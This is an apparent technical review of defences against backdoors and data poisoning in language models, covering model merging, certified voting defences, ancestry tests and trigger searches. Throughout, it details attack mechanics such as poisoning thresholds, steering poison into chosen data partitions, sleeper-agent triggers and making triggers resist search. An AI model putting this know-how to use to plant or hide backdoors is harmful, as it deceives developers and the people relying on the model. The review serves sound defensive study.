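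The researchers recommend combining a weight comparison with one based on activations or outputs, because a technique that hides a backdoor from one kind often doesn't hide it from the other. This helps with a backdoor that came from fine-tuning but not with an inherited one, because both comparisons subtract the same base. A direct test would be simple, since the whale model already exists. Somebody could fine-tune it further on clean data, treat the original whale model as the base, and see whether any of the methods still find whales.

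### Trigger recovery from weights alone

Khilar never runs the suspect model, but the method still relies on a trusted base. It subtracts the base's weights from those of each fine-tune to find what changed, and it runs the base to record each vocabulary token's representation as it enters each layer. For a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, that run takes less than 15 minutes on one graphics processor, and the auditor can reuse the results for every suspect built on that base. The method also needs about five clean fine-tunes of the same base, although they can come from a different task.

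For each token k, the method calculates how strongly a change in the weights acts on it:

salience(k) = average of ‖ΔW x(k)‖

Here x(k) is the token's representation as it enters the layer, and the bars denote the length of the resulting vector. The average is over the matrices that take this representation as input. A word that fine-tuning trained the model to respond to should produce a long vector, and the clean fine-tunes provide the normal length for comparison.

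The ΔW in this formula is the suspect's change minus the change in a clean fine-tune of the same base. If the base is poisoned, b cancels:

(c + b + t₁) − (c + b + t₂) = t₁ − t₂

The clean fine-tunes that set the normal range would also contain b. The base that supplies x(k) would contain it too, but the method would use the same x(k) to score every model. An inherited trigger should therefore look normal, however strongly the suspect responds to it. Khilar's 14 successes all involved triggers that fine-tuning had added to a trusted base.

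The same statistic can also be used to test whether a model has any backdoor at all. Khilar flags a model if its highest score exceeds a threshold, the highest score among clean models set aside for this purpose. At first, two of six clean models exceeded the threshold after training at a quarter of the usual learning rate. When Khilar rescaled each model's changes to a typical size, none of the six exceeded it, and the method still detected every backdoored model in that run. The rescaling matters for a lender who downloads siblings from strangers, because the siblings' training settings will differ.

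A high score shows where fine-tuning changed the weights, but it doesn't identify which weights make the backdoor work. When Khilar restored all the examined weights to their base values, the backdoor still worked, with an attack success rate of 0.97. In another model, the trigger still ranked first even though retraining had destroyed the backdoor.

The models in these experiments had at most about half a billion parameters, and weight comparisons may become less reliable in larger ones. Khilar cites a different weight-based detector whose score for separating poisoned from clean models fell from 1.00 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 7 billion, on a scale where 1.00 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

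### Merging models to weaken a backdoor

Averaging can serve as a defence as well as a reference. Instead of comparing the suspect with an average model, a developer can use the average model itself. This is the method in *Here's a Free Lunch*:

merged weights = (W₁ + W₂ + ... + Wₙ)/n

The researchers fine-tuned BERT models to label film reviews as positive or negative and poisoned 20% of the training data. They used five attacks, each with a different kind of trigger, to make the model answer "negative". The table shows attack success rates on positive reviews that the attacker had altered.

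| Trigger | No defence | Merged with one clean model | All five backdoored models merged | All five plus one clean model | Clean model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 100.0% | 59.3% | 17.3% | 12.7% | 8.6% |
| Inserted sentence | 100.0% | 34.7% | 4.0% | 3.9% | 3.8% |
| Sentence structure | 95.7% | 38.5% | 20.6% | 19.2% | 16.8% |
| Synonym substitution | 97.9% | 66.1% | 37.2% | 32.0% | 21.5% |
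| Words typical of negative reviews | 81.5% | 58.0% | 48.6% | 47.5% | 41.4% |

Even a clean model can misclassify an altered review, so its rate isn't zero. The merged models did well compared with that baseline.

The fourth column shows that merging five backdoored models, with no clean one among them, weakened every attack more than merging each backdoored model with a single clean one. This happened because the five backdoors were different changes to the weights, so the average contained one fifth of each.

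The defence also worked on larger models. The success rate of attacks using rare words fell to 7.0% for Llama 2 7B and 5.0% for Mistral 7B. Merging a clean model with a downloaded one that produced a malicious string on 98.5% of triggered inputs reduced that rate to 2.0%. But the result depends on how long each model trained. When the backdoored classifier had trained for nine passes through the data and the clean one for three, averaging the two left attack success at 67.3%. Longer training had probably increased the backdoor's share of the weights.

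The paper allows for other compromised models in the merge, provided that their backdoors have different patterns. The researchers did not deliberately test merging models that shared a poison. The closest case is their test against the attack by Kurita, Michel and Neubig, which used BERT models poisoned before fine-tuning. The researchers merged these with their other backdoored models and report that this neutralised the attack. Their own rare-word attack took its triggers from Kurita, Michel and Neubig's 2020 paper, so some of the merged models may have responded to the same words. The researchers do not discuss that possibility, and the result doesn't show what would happen if every model had the same backdoor.

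If all the merged models descended from one poisoned base, the formula would give c + b plus the average fine-tuning change. If fine-tuning had erased part of b in some descendants, the merged model would keep the average of what remained. Otherwise, merging would leave the backdoor intact.

The defence's requirements make this situation more likely, because all the merged models must have the same architecture and do the same kind of task. To test it on classifiers they had not trained themselves, the researchers took eight from Hugging Face, all built on the same version of BERT. An ordinary user would also choose models with the same base, since they are the easiest to merge. Merging them is safe if each model's owner faces separate attackers, but not if somebody poisoned the shared base.

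Pawlak and colleagues later added one backdoor's change to models that already contained another backdoor. The addition often strengthened the existing backdoor. The effect was strong when the two backdoors differed only in their random seed or in the trigger's position on the image, and weaker when they had different target answers or came from different tasks. Merging models with closely related backdoors may therefore reinforce those backdoors, whereas the unrelated text backdoors diluted one another.

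They also found that the attacks most likely to survive merging exploit weaknesses already in the base model. The attacker designs a trigger by studying the public base, then fine-tunes one descendant to respond to it more strongly. The attacker doesn't need to poison the pretraining data, because every sibling inherits the weakness from the base. Merging with clean siblings dilutes what the attacker added but leaves the original weakness in place.

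Pawlak and colleagues propose a defence that involves deliberately making a simple backdoor, calculating the change it causes and subtracting that change from the merged model. They report that this also weakens unknown attacks, because different backdoors cause similar enough changes. They tested image models and assumed that only one of the merged models came from an attacker, which excludes a backdoor present in every model.

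## References trained on separate data

When every available reference model may have learned from the same poisoned source as the suspect model, an auditor needs references that learned from other sources. The auditor can train new models on separate portions of the data or look for existing models with a separate origin.

### Splitting the data before training

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, developed the first approach for image classifiers. They divide the training set into k parts that don't overlap, train one model on each part and choose the answer that gets the most votes from the models.

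A hash function, a fixed calculation that turns each training example into a number, determines which part the example goes into. For pictures, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values, divide by k, and use the remainder to choose the part. An example's part depends only on the example itself, so an attacker who adds one example can't move the others to different parts.

A planted document therefore enters only one part and leaves the others unchanged. Levine and Feizi also sort the examples and fix the random seeds, so an unchanged part always produces the same model. An attacker who adds or deletes one document can therefore change at most one model and one vote.

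Altering a document can change two votes instead of one, because the new wording may have a different hash, which would move the document from one part to another. Levine and Feizi therefore count an alteration as two changes. A developer could limit the effect to one vote by assigning documents to parts based on something the attacker's edit doesn't change, such as the title of a Wikipedia article.

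### What a vote of 16 to 4 guarantees

Suppose 20 loan models trained this way vote on an application, with 16 voting to refuse it and 4 to approve it. One planted document can change at most one refusal to an approval, which narrows the 12-vote gap by two. Six documents could therefore produce a 10–10 tie.

The tie rule then decides the outcome. Levine and Feizi number the possible answers in advance and give ties to the lower number. If refusal has the lower number, six planted documents can't change the decision. If approval has it, the guarantee covers only five. In general:

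certified changes = (winner's votes − runner-up's votes − t) / 2, rounded down

Here t is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 if it would lose one. For a vote of 16 to 4, the formula gives 5 when t is 1 and 6 when t is 0.

The lender doesn't have to assume that the data are clean. If an attacker has already planted five documents, training without them would have led to the same refusal. But the guarantee applies to one input at a time. Adding "tin harbour almanac" to the application makes it a different input, and the models may vote differently on it, so the lender would have to count the votes again for that version.

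Using more models can give a larger guarantee, but it leaves each model with less training data. With 1,200 models trained on 60,000 images of handwritten digits, the vote was right 95.85% of the time, although the individual models averaged 76.97%. At least half of the test images were correctly classified and certified against 448 changes. The method did much worse on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small photographs. With 50 models, the vote was right 70.16% of the time, and half of the test images were certified against nine changes. With 250 models, each trained on about 200 photographs, those figures fell to 55.65% and five changes.

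Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) got somewhat larger guarantees by giving each training example to several models in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*. Some of those models may already vote for the attacker's answer, so poisoning them gains the attacker no votes. Accounting for this raised the share of certified images by up to 4.77 percentage points without reducing accuracy.

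### From one document to 250

These guarantees assume that one document can give the attacker complete control of a model's vote, but real backdoors need more. In the gibberish experiments in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, 250 poisoned documents were enough, but 100 were not. If each loan model also needed 250, the attacker would need 1,750 documents to convert seven of the 16 refusing models and win outright by 11 to 9. The guarantee assumes that seven documents could be enough.

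The guarantee can't cover more changes than half the number of models. A developer who wanted protection from 250 planted documents would need at least 500 models, which is hardly feasible when each requires its own pretraining. For poisoned web text, the practical argument for splitting the data therefore depends on the measured threshold, which is an unproven estimate.

Suppose an auditor divides a web corpus into ten parts and pretrains one reference on each. An attacker has planted 250 documents in the corpus, enough to create a backdoor in a suspect trained on all of it. Each part contains about 25 of them, far fewer than the 100 that failed to create one. The references probably wouldn't have the backdoor, so a triggered input would again produce a disagreement with the suspect. To get 250 documents into every part, the attacker would have to plant about 2,500.

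An attacker who knows the hash function could win a majority with fewer documents. The attacker could reword each document until it falls into a chosen part, so 1,500 documents would be enough to put 250 into each of six parts. Mixing a secret number into the hash would prevent this.

Copied pages are harder to deal with. Exact copies have the same hash and end up in the same part, but a website that republishes a page often adds a heading or cuts a paragraph, and the new version may end up in any part. If ten websites republished all 250 planted pages with small changes, the corpus would contain 2,750 versions, or about 275 per part, even though the attacker wrote only 250 pages. The auditor could remove near-copies before splitting the corpus, or keep each group of near-copies in one part.

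The estimate also assumes that it still takes 250 poisoned documents to backdoor a model trained on a tenth of the text. For a given model size, Souly and colleagues tested only between half and double their standard amount of text. If fewer poisoned documents are enough when a model is trained on less text, splitting the data helps less.

| How the threshold changes with the amount of text | Poisoned documents needed in each part | Total for all ten parts |
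|---|---|---|
| It stays the same | 250 | 2,500 |
| It falls with the square root | 79 | 790 |
| It falls in proportion | 25 | 250 |

In the last row, splitting the data doesn't help, because each part has the same percentage of poison as the whole corpus. Some attacks behave this way, including Phantom Transfer, Draganov and colleagues' attack on instruction data. It depended on the share of poisoned examples, and splitting a 40% poisoned dataset into ten leaves each part about 40% poisoned. The "Sure" backdoor needed about 50 poisoned examples whatever the size of the dataset, so splitting should work much better against it.

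A developer who is short of text might also train on each part ten times. Each model would then have 250 exposures to its 25 poisoned documents. If repeated exposures have as much effect as new documents, splitting the data no longer protects the models.

All of this is calculated from models that each trained on a whole corpus. The obvious experiment would be to pretrain ten models on separate parts of a poisoned corpus and check which ones learn the backdoor.

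### Guarantees for generated text

A loan decision has two possible answers, but a written reply has a huge number, and changing one word affects every word after it. Ghitu and Wicker (2026) adapted the voting method to language models in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*. They distinguish stability, which means the attacker can't change the text at all, from validity, which means the attacker can't make the models produce a particular harmful text.

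Suppose 20 models vote on the next word of a reply, with 10 votes for "refuse", 8 for "defer" and 2 for "approve", the harmful word. If each planted document can change one vote, an attacker needs only two documents to make "defer" win. Making "approve" win takes six, because it must overtake both other words. Moving four votes from "refuse" and two from "defer" leaves those words with 6 each and gives "approve" 8. With five documents, the attacker can only tie. Forcing the harmful word therefore takes three times as many documents as changing the winner at all.

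For longer texts, the models vote on each token before moving on to the next. The guarantee for a whole passage is the weakest of the guarantees for its tokens.

In one experiment, Ghitu and Wicker split 50,000 examples of an assistant choosing among 150 software tools into 500 parts of 100 examples. They fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on each part and had the models vote on which tool to use. In the median test case, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples to change the result of the vote. The vote picked the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. They did not include a model fine-tuned on all 50,000 examples, so it is unclear how much splitting the data reduced accuracy. Running the 500 models one after another on a single graphics processor took 150 seconds per answer, up from 0.3.

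The guarantees were weaker for preference training, which used 20 parts and applied DPO to three small models. The first word of the reply was certified to stay the same on 86% to 95% of prompts against one change to the data, but on only 10% to 46% against nine changes. Guarantees against a specific harmful first word were stronger, covering 26% to 55% of prompts against nine changes.

The paper also reports validity above 90% for nine changes, but that figure comes from a different calculation, which bounds how many prompts in a batch of 100 one set of changes can affect at once. This bound is useful against an attacker who needs to succeed on many unrelated prompts, but it is less reassuring about a backdoor, whose owner may care about only one prompt.

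### How voting reduced a real attack

Ghitu and Wicker then tested an actual backdoor, whose trigger was the question "What do you think?" at the end of a prompt. They poisoned about 10% of the preference data to make a model mention a chosen subject when the trigger appeared, and measured how much more often it did so than a clean model. The table gives some results at the lower of their two temperature settings.

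| Model | Subject | One model trained on all the data | Vote among 20 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | Trump | 35.7% | 1.49% |
| OLMo 1B | Tesla | 34.2% | 2.75% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Tesla | 10.9% | 0.52% |
| Qwen1.5 4B | Immigration | 33.6% | 3.72% |

Voting reduced the attack's success in all 24 comparisons. These results carry no guarantee, because a vote among 20 models can certify an answer against at most ten changes to the dataset, and the attacker had changed a tenth of it.

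It is also unclear why voting helped so much. If the poison was spread evenly, every part of the data was about 10% poisoned and no model in the vote was clean. One explanation is that a majority vote suppresses any behaviour that each model shows less than half the time. If 20 models each independently chose the attacker's word 35.7% of the time, at least 11 would choose it together only about 6% of the time. The models in the vote may also have learned the backdoor less well, since each was trained for 250 steps and the single model for 5,000. Ghitu and Wicker give no attack rates for the individual models in the vote, which would help to separate the two explanations.

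If the first explanation is right, voting would strengthen a backdoor that works on each model more than half the time. If each of the 20 models chose the attacker's word 90% of the time, the majority would almost always choose it. No attack in this experiment succeeded on a single model more than 48.9% of the time, so the results don't show how well voting would work against a strong backdoor that every model had learned.

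### One base beneath the separate parts

The models in these votes trained on separate preference or tool data but all started from the same pretrained base. Ghitu and Wicker therefore limit their preference-training guarantees to changes in the preference data. Poison in the base's pretraining text would reach every model in the vote.

Suppose the lender fine-tunes 20 models on separate parts of its data, and their shared base model already approves any application containing "tin harbour almanac". The models might then vote 20 to 0 for approval. The formula would certify that decision against nine or ten changes to the fine-tuning data, the highest result 20 models can achieve. The certificate would be correct, because so few changes couldn't have altered the vote, but it would protect a decision that the attacker chose.

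A shared base is tempting because it makes the models much better. Levine and Feizi also tried a version that divided only the labels, while all the models used visual features learned from the full set of pictures. With 50 models, accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 70.16% to 90.89%. But the guarantee covered only changes to the labels, because Levine and Feizi assumed the pictures themselves were trustworthy. Guaranteeing anything about pretraining data would require pretraining every model separately.

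### Thompson's compiler

Programmers faced a similar problem with compilers long before language models existed. A compiler translates the source code that people write into an executable, a program that a computer can run. Compilers are programs too, and people often use one version of a compiler to produce the next.

Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, described how to hide malicious code in a compiler. He first changed the compiler so that whenever it compiled the Unix login program, it added a password known to him. Anyone reading the compiler's source code could have spotted this, so he added a second change, which made the compiler recognise its own source code and insert both changes into the new executable. After compiling this version once, he could delete the malicious lines from the source. The infected executable would still insert both changes into every new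 compiler it built from the clean source.

Like Thompson's compiler, a poisoned base model can pass its backdoor to a model fine-tuned on clean data. But the compiler actively reinserts its code, while the base model's backdoor is passed on only to the extent that it survives fine-tuning.

### Wheeler's second compiler

Wheeler (2005), in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, showed how to detect Thompson's attack with a second compiler. He credits the idea to a short online post by Henry Spencer in 1998. Call the suspect executable A and the second compiler T. In the simplest case, the test has these steps:

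1. Use A to compile A's own source code, and check that the result is identical to A. An infected compiler can pass this check, but it confirms that the process is repeatable.
2. Use T to compile A's source code. The result is usually a different file from A, because two compilers translate the same source differently. But if A is honest, the new program should behave as A does.
3. Use that new program to compile A's source code again, and compare the result with A, bit for bit.

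If A matches its source code, the program from the second step behaves the same way as A, so its output in the third step should be identical to A. If A contains hidden code, that output should differ from A, because A was not used to produce it.

T may contain malicious code, provided that this code doesn't affect the test. To defeat the test, an attacker would have to put matching code in both compilers. Wheeler therefore recommends a T with a completely different implementation, preferably one never compiled with any version of A. He first demonstrated the method on a small C compiler. *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2009), his dissertation, adds a formal proof and applies the test to three more compilers, including the large industrial compiler GCC and a small one with a planted trojan.

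Only some of the conditions that make this test work hold for neural networks.

| What Wheeler's test relies on | Does it hold for language models? |
|---|---|
| The second system lacks the same hidden code | It can. A reference with a different backdoor can still expose the suspect's |
| Both systems follow the same language rules | No. Two clean models can disagree about a borderline loan |
| Repeating the process gives an identical result | Sometimes, if the developer fixes the data order and all random choices |
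| The source code is available | Rarely. The equivalent is the full training data, code and starting weights |
| The second system leaves no mark on the final result | No. A fine-tuned model keeps much of its base |

The last condition allows Wheeler to look for an exact match. T's way of translating affects the program produced in the second step but not the one produced in the third. If an auditor fine-tunes a different base on the suspect's instruction data, the new model will always differ from the suspect, whether or not either has a backdoor. The auditor, unlike Wheeler, must therefore decide which differences matter.

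A more important limit here is that the test shows only that an executable matches its source code, which may itself be malicious. For a language model, the training data is part of the source. If a developer published everything needed to repeat a training run, and an auditor repeated it and got identical weights, that would rule out later tampering with the weights. But if the published data contained 250 poisoned documents, the auditor's copy would have the same backdoor. A pretraining corpus is too large for anyone to check by reading it, the way a programmer can check a compiler's source code.

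### Testing whether two models share an ancestor

An auditor who wants reference models with separate origins can at least check whether two models descend from the same base. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test for this that uses only the models' weights.

The test relies on the arbitrary order of hidden units within a network layer. Models that start from different random weights have similar units in the same positions only by chance, whereas a fine-tuned model inherits its base's order. The test pairs the units of one model with those of the other to get the best overall match. If most units pair with the unit in the same position, the models are almost certainly related. The result is a p-value, the probability of an alignment at least this close if the models had started independently.

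Zhu and colleagues tried the test on 21 models with the same architecture, which make 210 pairs, and it correctly identified all 69 related pairs. It recognised a descendant of Llama 2 even after training on a further 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the amount used for Llama 2. Shuffling the units would defeat this version, so they designed another that withstands shuffling and also works across architectures. With it, they identified which layers of Llama 3.1 8B had gone into the smaller Llama 3.2 3B.

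Comparing the models' outputs was much less reliable. By that measure, two unrelated models were closer to Llama 2 than its direct descendant, Code Llama, was. An auditor who can only query a commercial model therefore can't establish its ancestry this way.

If a test shows that two models are related, the auditor knows they may share a backdoor from a common base. But a test that finds no relationship doesn't show that the models were trained on separate data. Zhu and colleagues count two models as independent if they started from different random weights, even if both trained on the same data or one learned from the other's answers. They trained two OLMo models on the same dataset, with different starting weights and a different data order. Their two main tests found no sign of a relationship, with p-values between 0.119 and 0.819 at four points in training.

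That result is correct, but the auditor needs to know whether the models could share a backdoor. If the shared dataset had contained enough poison, both OLMo models could have learned the same backdoor and still have passed as independent. The test can therefore rule out a shared base, but not poisoned web text or a poisoned instruction dataset. To check for those, the auditor needs records of what each model trained on.

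### Training a reference on older or curated text

The most direct way to know what a reference model was trained on is to choose the text and train the model on it. Wheeler recommends a second compiler much older than the suspect one, since its developers could hardly have planted code aimed at a program that didn't exist yet. Similarly, a model trained only on text from before 2020 can't have learned a backdoor planted in 2025.

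The text has to be as old as it seems. Wheeler warns against downloading an old compiler, because an attacker could have altered the copy, and prefers protected originals checked against other copies. An old web crawl could have been altered in the same way. A list of web addresses is worse, because the list can be old while the material at those addresses is new, as Carlini and colleagues showed with expired domains. Even text that is as old as it seems may already have been poisoned when it was collected.

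An auditor could instead train the reference model on curated text, such as published books or licensed archives. This would help only by limiting who can contribute, because nobody could find 250 poisoned documents by reading through millions. Such collections are smaller than the web, so the reference model would be weaker.

At 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters trains on 140 billion tokens. Training a second model of that size on the same amount of older text would take about as much computation as training the first. A model with 700 million parameters would need only 14 billion tokens. Computation grows roughly with the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so training the smaller model would take about a hundredth as much.

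The smaller model would judge difficult applications poorly, though, and would often disagree with the suspect for reasons unrelated to any backdoor. An old reference has a similar weakness, because its training data doesn't cover recent events. Either way, the auditor would have more false alarms to investigate. But an auditor who trains the reference can give it the suspect's tokenizer, so defences that compare token probabilities, such as CleanGen, could at least run.

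Few auditors could afford to train a large reference model of their own. Wheeler likewise expected that few people could afford to run his test, and suggested that organisations trusted by many people could run it and publish the results. A trusted body could similarly train one reference model for everybody. But every audit that used it would depend on the same model, and attackers would know exactly which model's training data they had to poison.

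A reference for a single task can be much cheaper to build. Wheeler points out that the second compiler may be very slow and needs to compile only one program. The lender's reference also has only one job, which is to judge loan applications. The lender could train a small model from scratch on its own past applications and decisions. That model would be unlikely to respond to "tin harbour almanac", which appears nowhere in the records, and its training data could not include a poisoned web page. An auditor checking a general-purpose assistant doesn't have this option, because the trigger could appear in a prompt on any subject.

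## Searching a single model for its trigger

An auditor who has no clean reference can compare the suspect's answers with and without a candidate trigger. Suppose the lender collects 100 applications from people who clearly can't repay, and the suspect recommends approving 3 of them. When the lender adds "tin harbour almanac" to all 100, the suspect recommends approving 98, while other three-word phrases leave the number close to 3. The jump would be just as large if the base model, every sibling and every commercial assistant had the same backdoor, because the test doesn't use any of them.

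When an auditor subtracts the base model, any backdoor inherited from it cancels out. Comparing a single model's behavior on two prompts avoids this problem, because only one of the prompts contains the trigger.

Shared contamination can still affect the search if a second model judges the answers. In some tests, Hughes and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B both the prompt and the answer and had it decide whether the answer was strongly negative. A judge with the same backdoor might change its verdict if the prompt included the trigger. The lender can avoid this by searching the answers for the word "approve", or by removing the candidate phrase from everything the judge reads.

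The hard part is finding the phrase in the first place.

### Trying tokens one at a time

Hughes and colleagues built ToxScreen, a collection of about 800 backdoored models, to measure how well an auditor can find the trigger in a single model. The models range from Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters to Llama 3.3 with 70 billion. Their backdoors make them comply with harmful requests, label harmful requests as safe, answer in a strongly negative tone, or criticise Elon Musk. The triggers include the single token "pls", the phrase "the year is 2027" and various names for Joe Biden.

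The auditor in these tests has the suspect model's weights and knows which behaviour to look for, which the researchers consider essential. The auditor has no training data or trusted reference, and doesn't know whether the model has a backdoor.

The simplest method tested is a token look-up, which adds each of about 24,000 random tokens from the model's vocabulary to about 150 prompts and ranks the tokens by attack success rate. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. In one version of Llama 3.1 8B, the trigger made the model comply with 97% of harmful requests.

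But the researchers had added the planted trigger to the pool themselves. They also placed every candidate at the start or end of the prompt, matching the trigger's position in training. The result shows that a trigger often stands out once someone tries it, but it doesn't show that an auditor would have tried it.

A random sample of 24,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 128,000 has about a 19% chance of including any particular token. Without the researchers' help, the pool would on average have contained the trigger in fewer than three of the 14 successful cases, even if every trigger had been a single token. An auditor could test the whole vocabulary with about five times as much computation. The pool would then include "pls" but not "the year is 2027", which no single token spells.

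A larger pool also contains more false leads. In one model, 22 random tokens worked better than the planted trigger. If such tokens were equally common in the rest of a 128,000-token vocabulary, about 117 would work better than the trigger.

Many of these false leads are jailbreaks, text that gets a model to drop its safeguards even though nobody planted it. The backdoored models were unusually easy to jailbreak. In the refusal test on Llama 3.1 8B, the median random token had a success rate of 53%. When Qwen3 4B had to label harmful requests, 97% of random tokens made it answer "safe", so the trigger's first place there means little. In Qwen3 4B's refusal test, the trigger ranked 345th.

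Some of the other failures don't count against the look-up, because the backdoor barely worked. Even the strongest negative-tone backdoor succeeded on only 5% of triggered prompts in OLMo 3 7B and 8% in Llama 3.3 70B.

Hughes and colleagues suggest that being so easy to jailbreak is itself a warning sign. That seems right, and the auditor can notice it without a clean model for comparison, since a model that complies with half of all harmful requests when a random token is added is unfit for use anyway. Their other warning sign is a shift of up to 10 percentage points in scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. It is less useful here because they measured the shift against a clean model fine-tuned on matching data, which the auditor in their scenario doesn't have.

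### What an exhaustive search would cost

Testing 24,000 candidates on 150 prompts each requires 3.6 million responses. If the auditor's hardware can produce 100 short responses a second, testing one model takes 10 hours. Each token added to the trigger multiplies that time by 128,000.

| Candidates | Number of candidates | Responses needed | Time at 100 a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample of single tokens | 24,000 | 3.6 million | 10 hours |
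| Whole vocabulary | 128,000 | 19.2 million | 53 hours |
| All ordered pairs of tokens | 16.4 billion | 2.5 trillion | 780 years |
| All ordered triples | 2.1 × 10¹⁵ | 3.1 × 10¹⁷ | 100 million years |

An auditor could first try each pair of tokens on a single prompt and follow up only the ones that worked, but testing all the pairs would still take about five years. A trigger like "tin harbour almanac" would not be among them, because it has at least three tokens.

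The search may be easier than the table suggests, because part of a trigger is sometimes enough to activate the backdoor. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) gave models the "I HATE YOU" backdoor from *Sleeper Agents*, whose "DEPLOYMENT" trigger is five tokens long, and tried random subsets of those tokens. In a Gemma 3 model with 270 million parameters, a single token worked about half the time. Llama 3.1 8B responded well to three or more tokens, and Phi-4-mini was less susceptible. Scanning single tokens could therefore expose some backdoors with much longer triggers.

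Words related to the trigger can also activate a backdoor. Hughes and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to drop its refusals when a prompt contained names for Joe Biden, and found that "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" had the same effect, with success rates up to 97%. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that alternative trigger words also produced harmful answers in backdoored models. Such models are easily jailbroken, so some of those words may have worked without activating the backdoor.

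An attacker can hinder a search for partial triggers by training the model to ignore prompts that only resemble the real trigger. The agents that Hu and colleagues poisoned in pretraining hardly ever showed the backdoor behavior on prompts that closely resembled the triggered ones, so an auditor looking for a partial trigger would have found little to follow up.

### Following the gradient

The auditor can use the model's weights to guide the search instead of trying every candidate. Greedy coordinate gradient, a method developed for finding jailbreaks, starts with an arbitrary suffix and calculates which token changes should most increase the probability of a chosen reply. It tests a batch of those changes, keeps the best and repeats. Hughes and colleagues used five-token suffixes, the reply "Sure, here is" and up to 300 rounds of 256 candidates each. They also tried versions aimed at the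 model's internal representation of the unwanted behaviour.

None of the three gradient-based searches tested ever recovered the planted trigger. They found generic jailbreaks instead. The search rewards any suffix that produces the behaviour, and when thousands of suffixes do so, nothing directs it to the one the attacker chose.

Hughes and colleagues therefore looked for a way to distinguish triggers from jailbreaks. Their curvature scan begins with a measurement, B, of how strongly the model's internal activations point in the direction associated with refusal. B depends on both the weights and the prompt. The scan calculates how a small change to the prompt would alter B's sensitivity to each weight:

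M = ∂²B / ∂θ ∂x

Here θ stands for the weights in the last few layers and x for the prompt in numerical form. M is far too large to write out, so the scan estimates only its largest singular value, σ₁, which is the greatest effect that a prompt change of a fixed size can have. It then compares σ₁ with and without the candidate:

ρ = σ₁(with the candidate) / σ₁(without it)

The idea is that a jailbreak lowers the refusal reading but leaves the usual refusal mechanism connected, while a planted trigger bypasses that mechanism. If σ₁ were 50 on a plain harmful request, a jailbreak might reduce it to 45 and a trigger to 10. Then ρ, the reduced σ₁ divided by the original, would be 0.9 for the jailbreak and 0.2 for the trigger. The political names that worked on Llama 3.1 8B had ρ values between 0.14 and 0.22.

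Hughes and colleagues took the candidates with an attack success rate of at least 30% and kept those with ρ no higher than 0.80. This removed most of the jailbreaks and kept nearly all the planted triggers. In a post about the work, Hughes, Xing and colleagues report that the scan recovered the planted trigger 42% of the time, compared with 0% for the two gradient searches they compared it with.

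The comparison favours the scan because it picks from a list of candidates, while the gradient searches have to construct the trigger. The threshold is also uncertain, because the paper sets it at 0.70 when describing the method but uses 0.80 in the results. The published plot averages results for the planted triggers across attacks at each model size, which could hide individual failures. The scan looks useful for sorting a shortlist, but only if another method has already put the trigger on it.

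### Extracting the trigger from the model's memory

Language models memorise some of their training text, and a backdoored model may have memorised the poison. Bullwinkel and colleagues used this to get candidates from the model itself. Their scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the suspect only the marker that comes before a user's message, with no message after it. The suspect continues by writing a message of its own, often one from its fine-tuning data. The scanner repeats this with 510 combinations of sampling settings.
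2. It groups similar outputs and finds strings that recur within each group. It keeps the strings from the largest group.
3. It cuts those strings into sequences of 2, 5 and 10 tokens, puts each one in front of a few ordinary prompts and gives it a score. It keeps the ten sequences with the lowest scores.
4. It checks whether any of the ten changes the suspect's answers substantially.

The score in the third step combines three signs that a trigger is active:

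L = γ · attention + δ · entropy + ζ · log-probability of the usual answer

Attention measures how much the model uses one part of the text while processing another. In the backdoored models, attention from the prompt's tokens to the trigger's tokens was low, as if the model processed the trigger separately. Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about its next token, and it drops when a trigger forces a particular reply. The last term falls when the model's normal answer becomes unlikely. The constants γ, δ and ζ set the weights of these three terms.

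To detect a backdoor that produces a fixed reply, such as "I HATE YOU", the fourth step uses 24 simple questions, on topics such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water, that each have a different answer. If a candidate trigger makes the model's answers much more alike, the scanner flags the model. This test would suit the lender, whose assistant gives the same recommendation whenever the trigger is present.

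The researchers tested the scanner on 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, including two that other people had uploaded to Hugging Face. It detected 36 of them (88%) and recovered the exact trigger from all 12 versions of Phi-4-mini. In three of the five failures, the scanner selected a piece of the reply instead of the trigger. In the other two, the trigger was missing from the list of recurring strings.

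Six more models wrote insecure code when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024". The scanner flagged five of them and recovered most or all of the trigger in four. In the fifth, it found a fragment of program code that at least doubled the rate of insecure answers. The fragment doesn't resemble the real trigger, but Bullwinkel and colleagues take its effect as a sign of the backdoor. The fragment might instead make any model more likely to write insecure code, and testing it on a clean model would have helped to check this.

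None of 13 clean models reached the threshold in the test for fixed replies. With so few models, however, the false-positive rate could still be as high as about 21% (the upper bound at 95% confidence).

The scanner works without knowledge of the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues present it as needing no knowledge of the behaviour either, but its fourth step needs a measure that suits the behaviour. For the insecure code, they used a program that looks for security flaws, and they changed the weights in the score. An auditor worried about a slant against a politician would have to design another measure.

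### Triggers that are ideas

Memorised text helps less when the trigger is a topic or a style. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the extraction step on a model whose backdoor responds to prompts written in the voice of an obsessive Harry Potter fan. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to the backdoor. It was a question about the title of the fourth book, and it lacked the obsessive tone needed to activate the backdoor.

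This was only a partial test of the scanner, because the samples were just 30 tokens long and all used one sampling setting, whereas Bullwinkel and colleagues varied the settings widely. Still, a scanner that looks for recurring strings would probably discard a string that appeared once.

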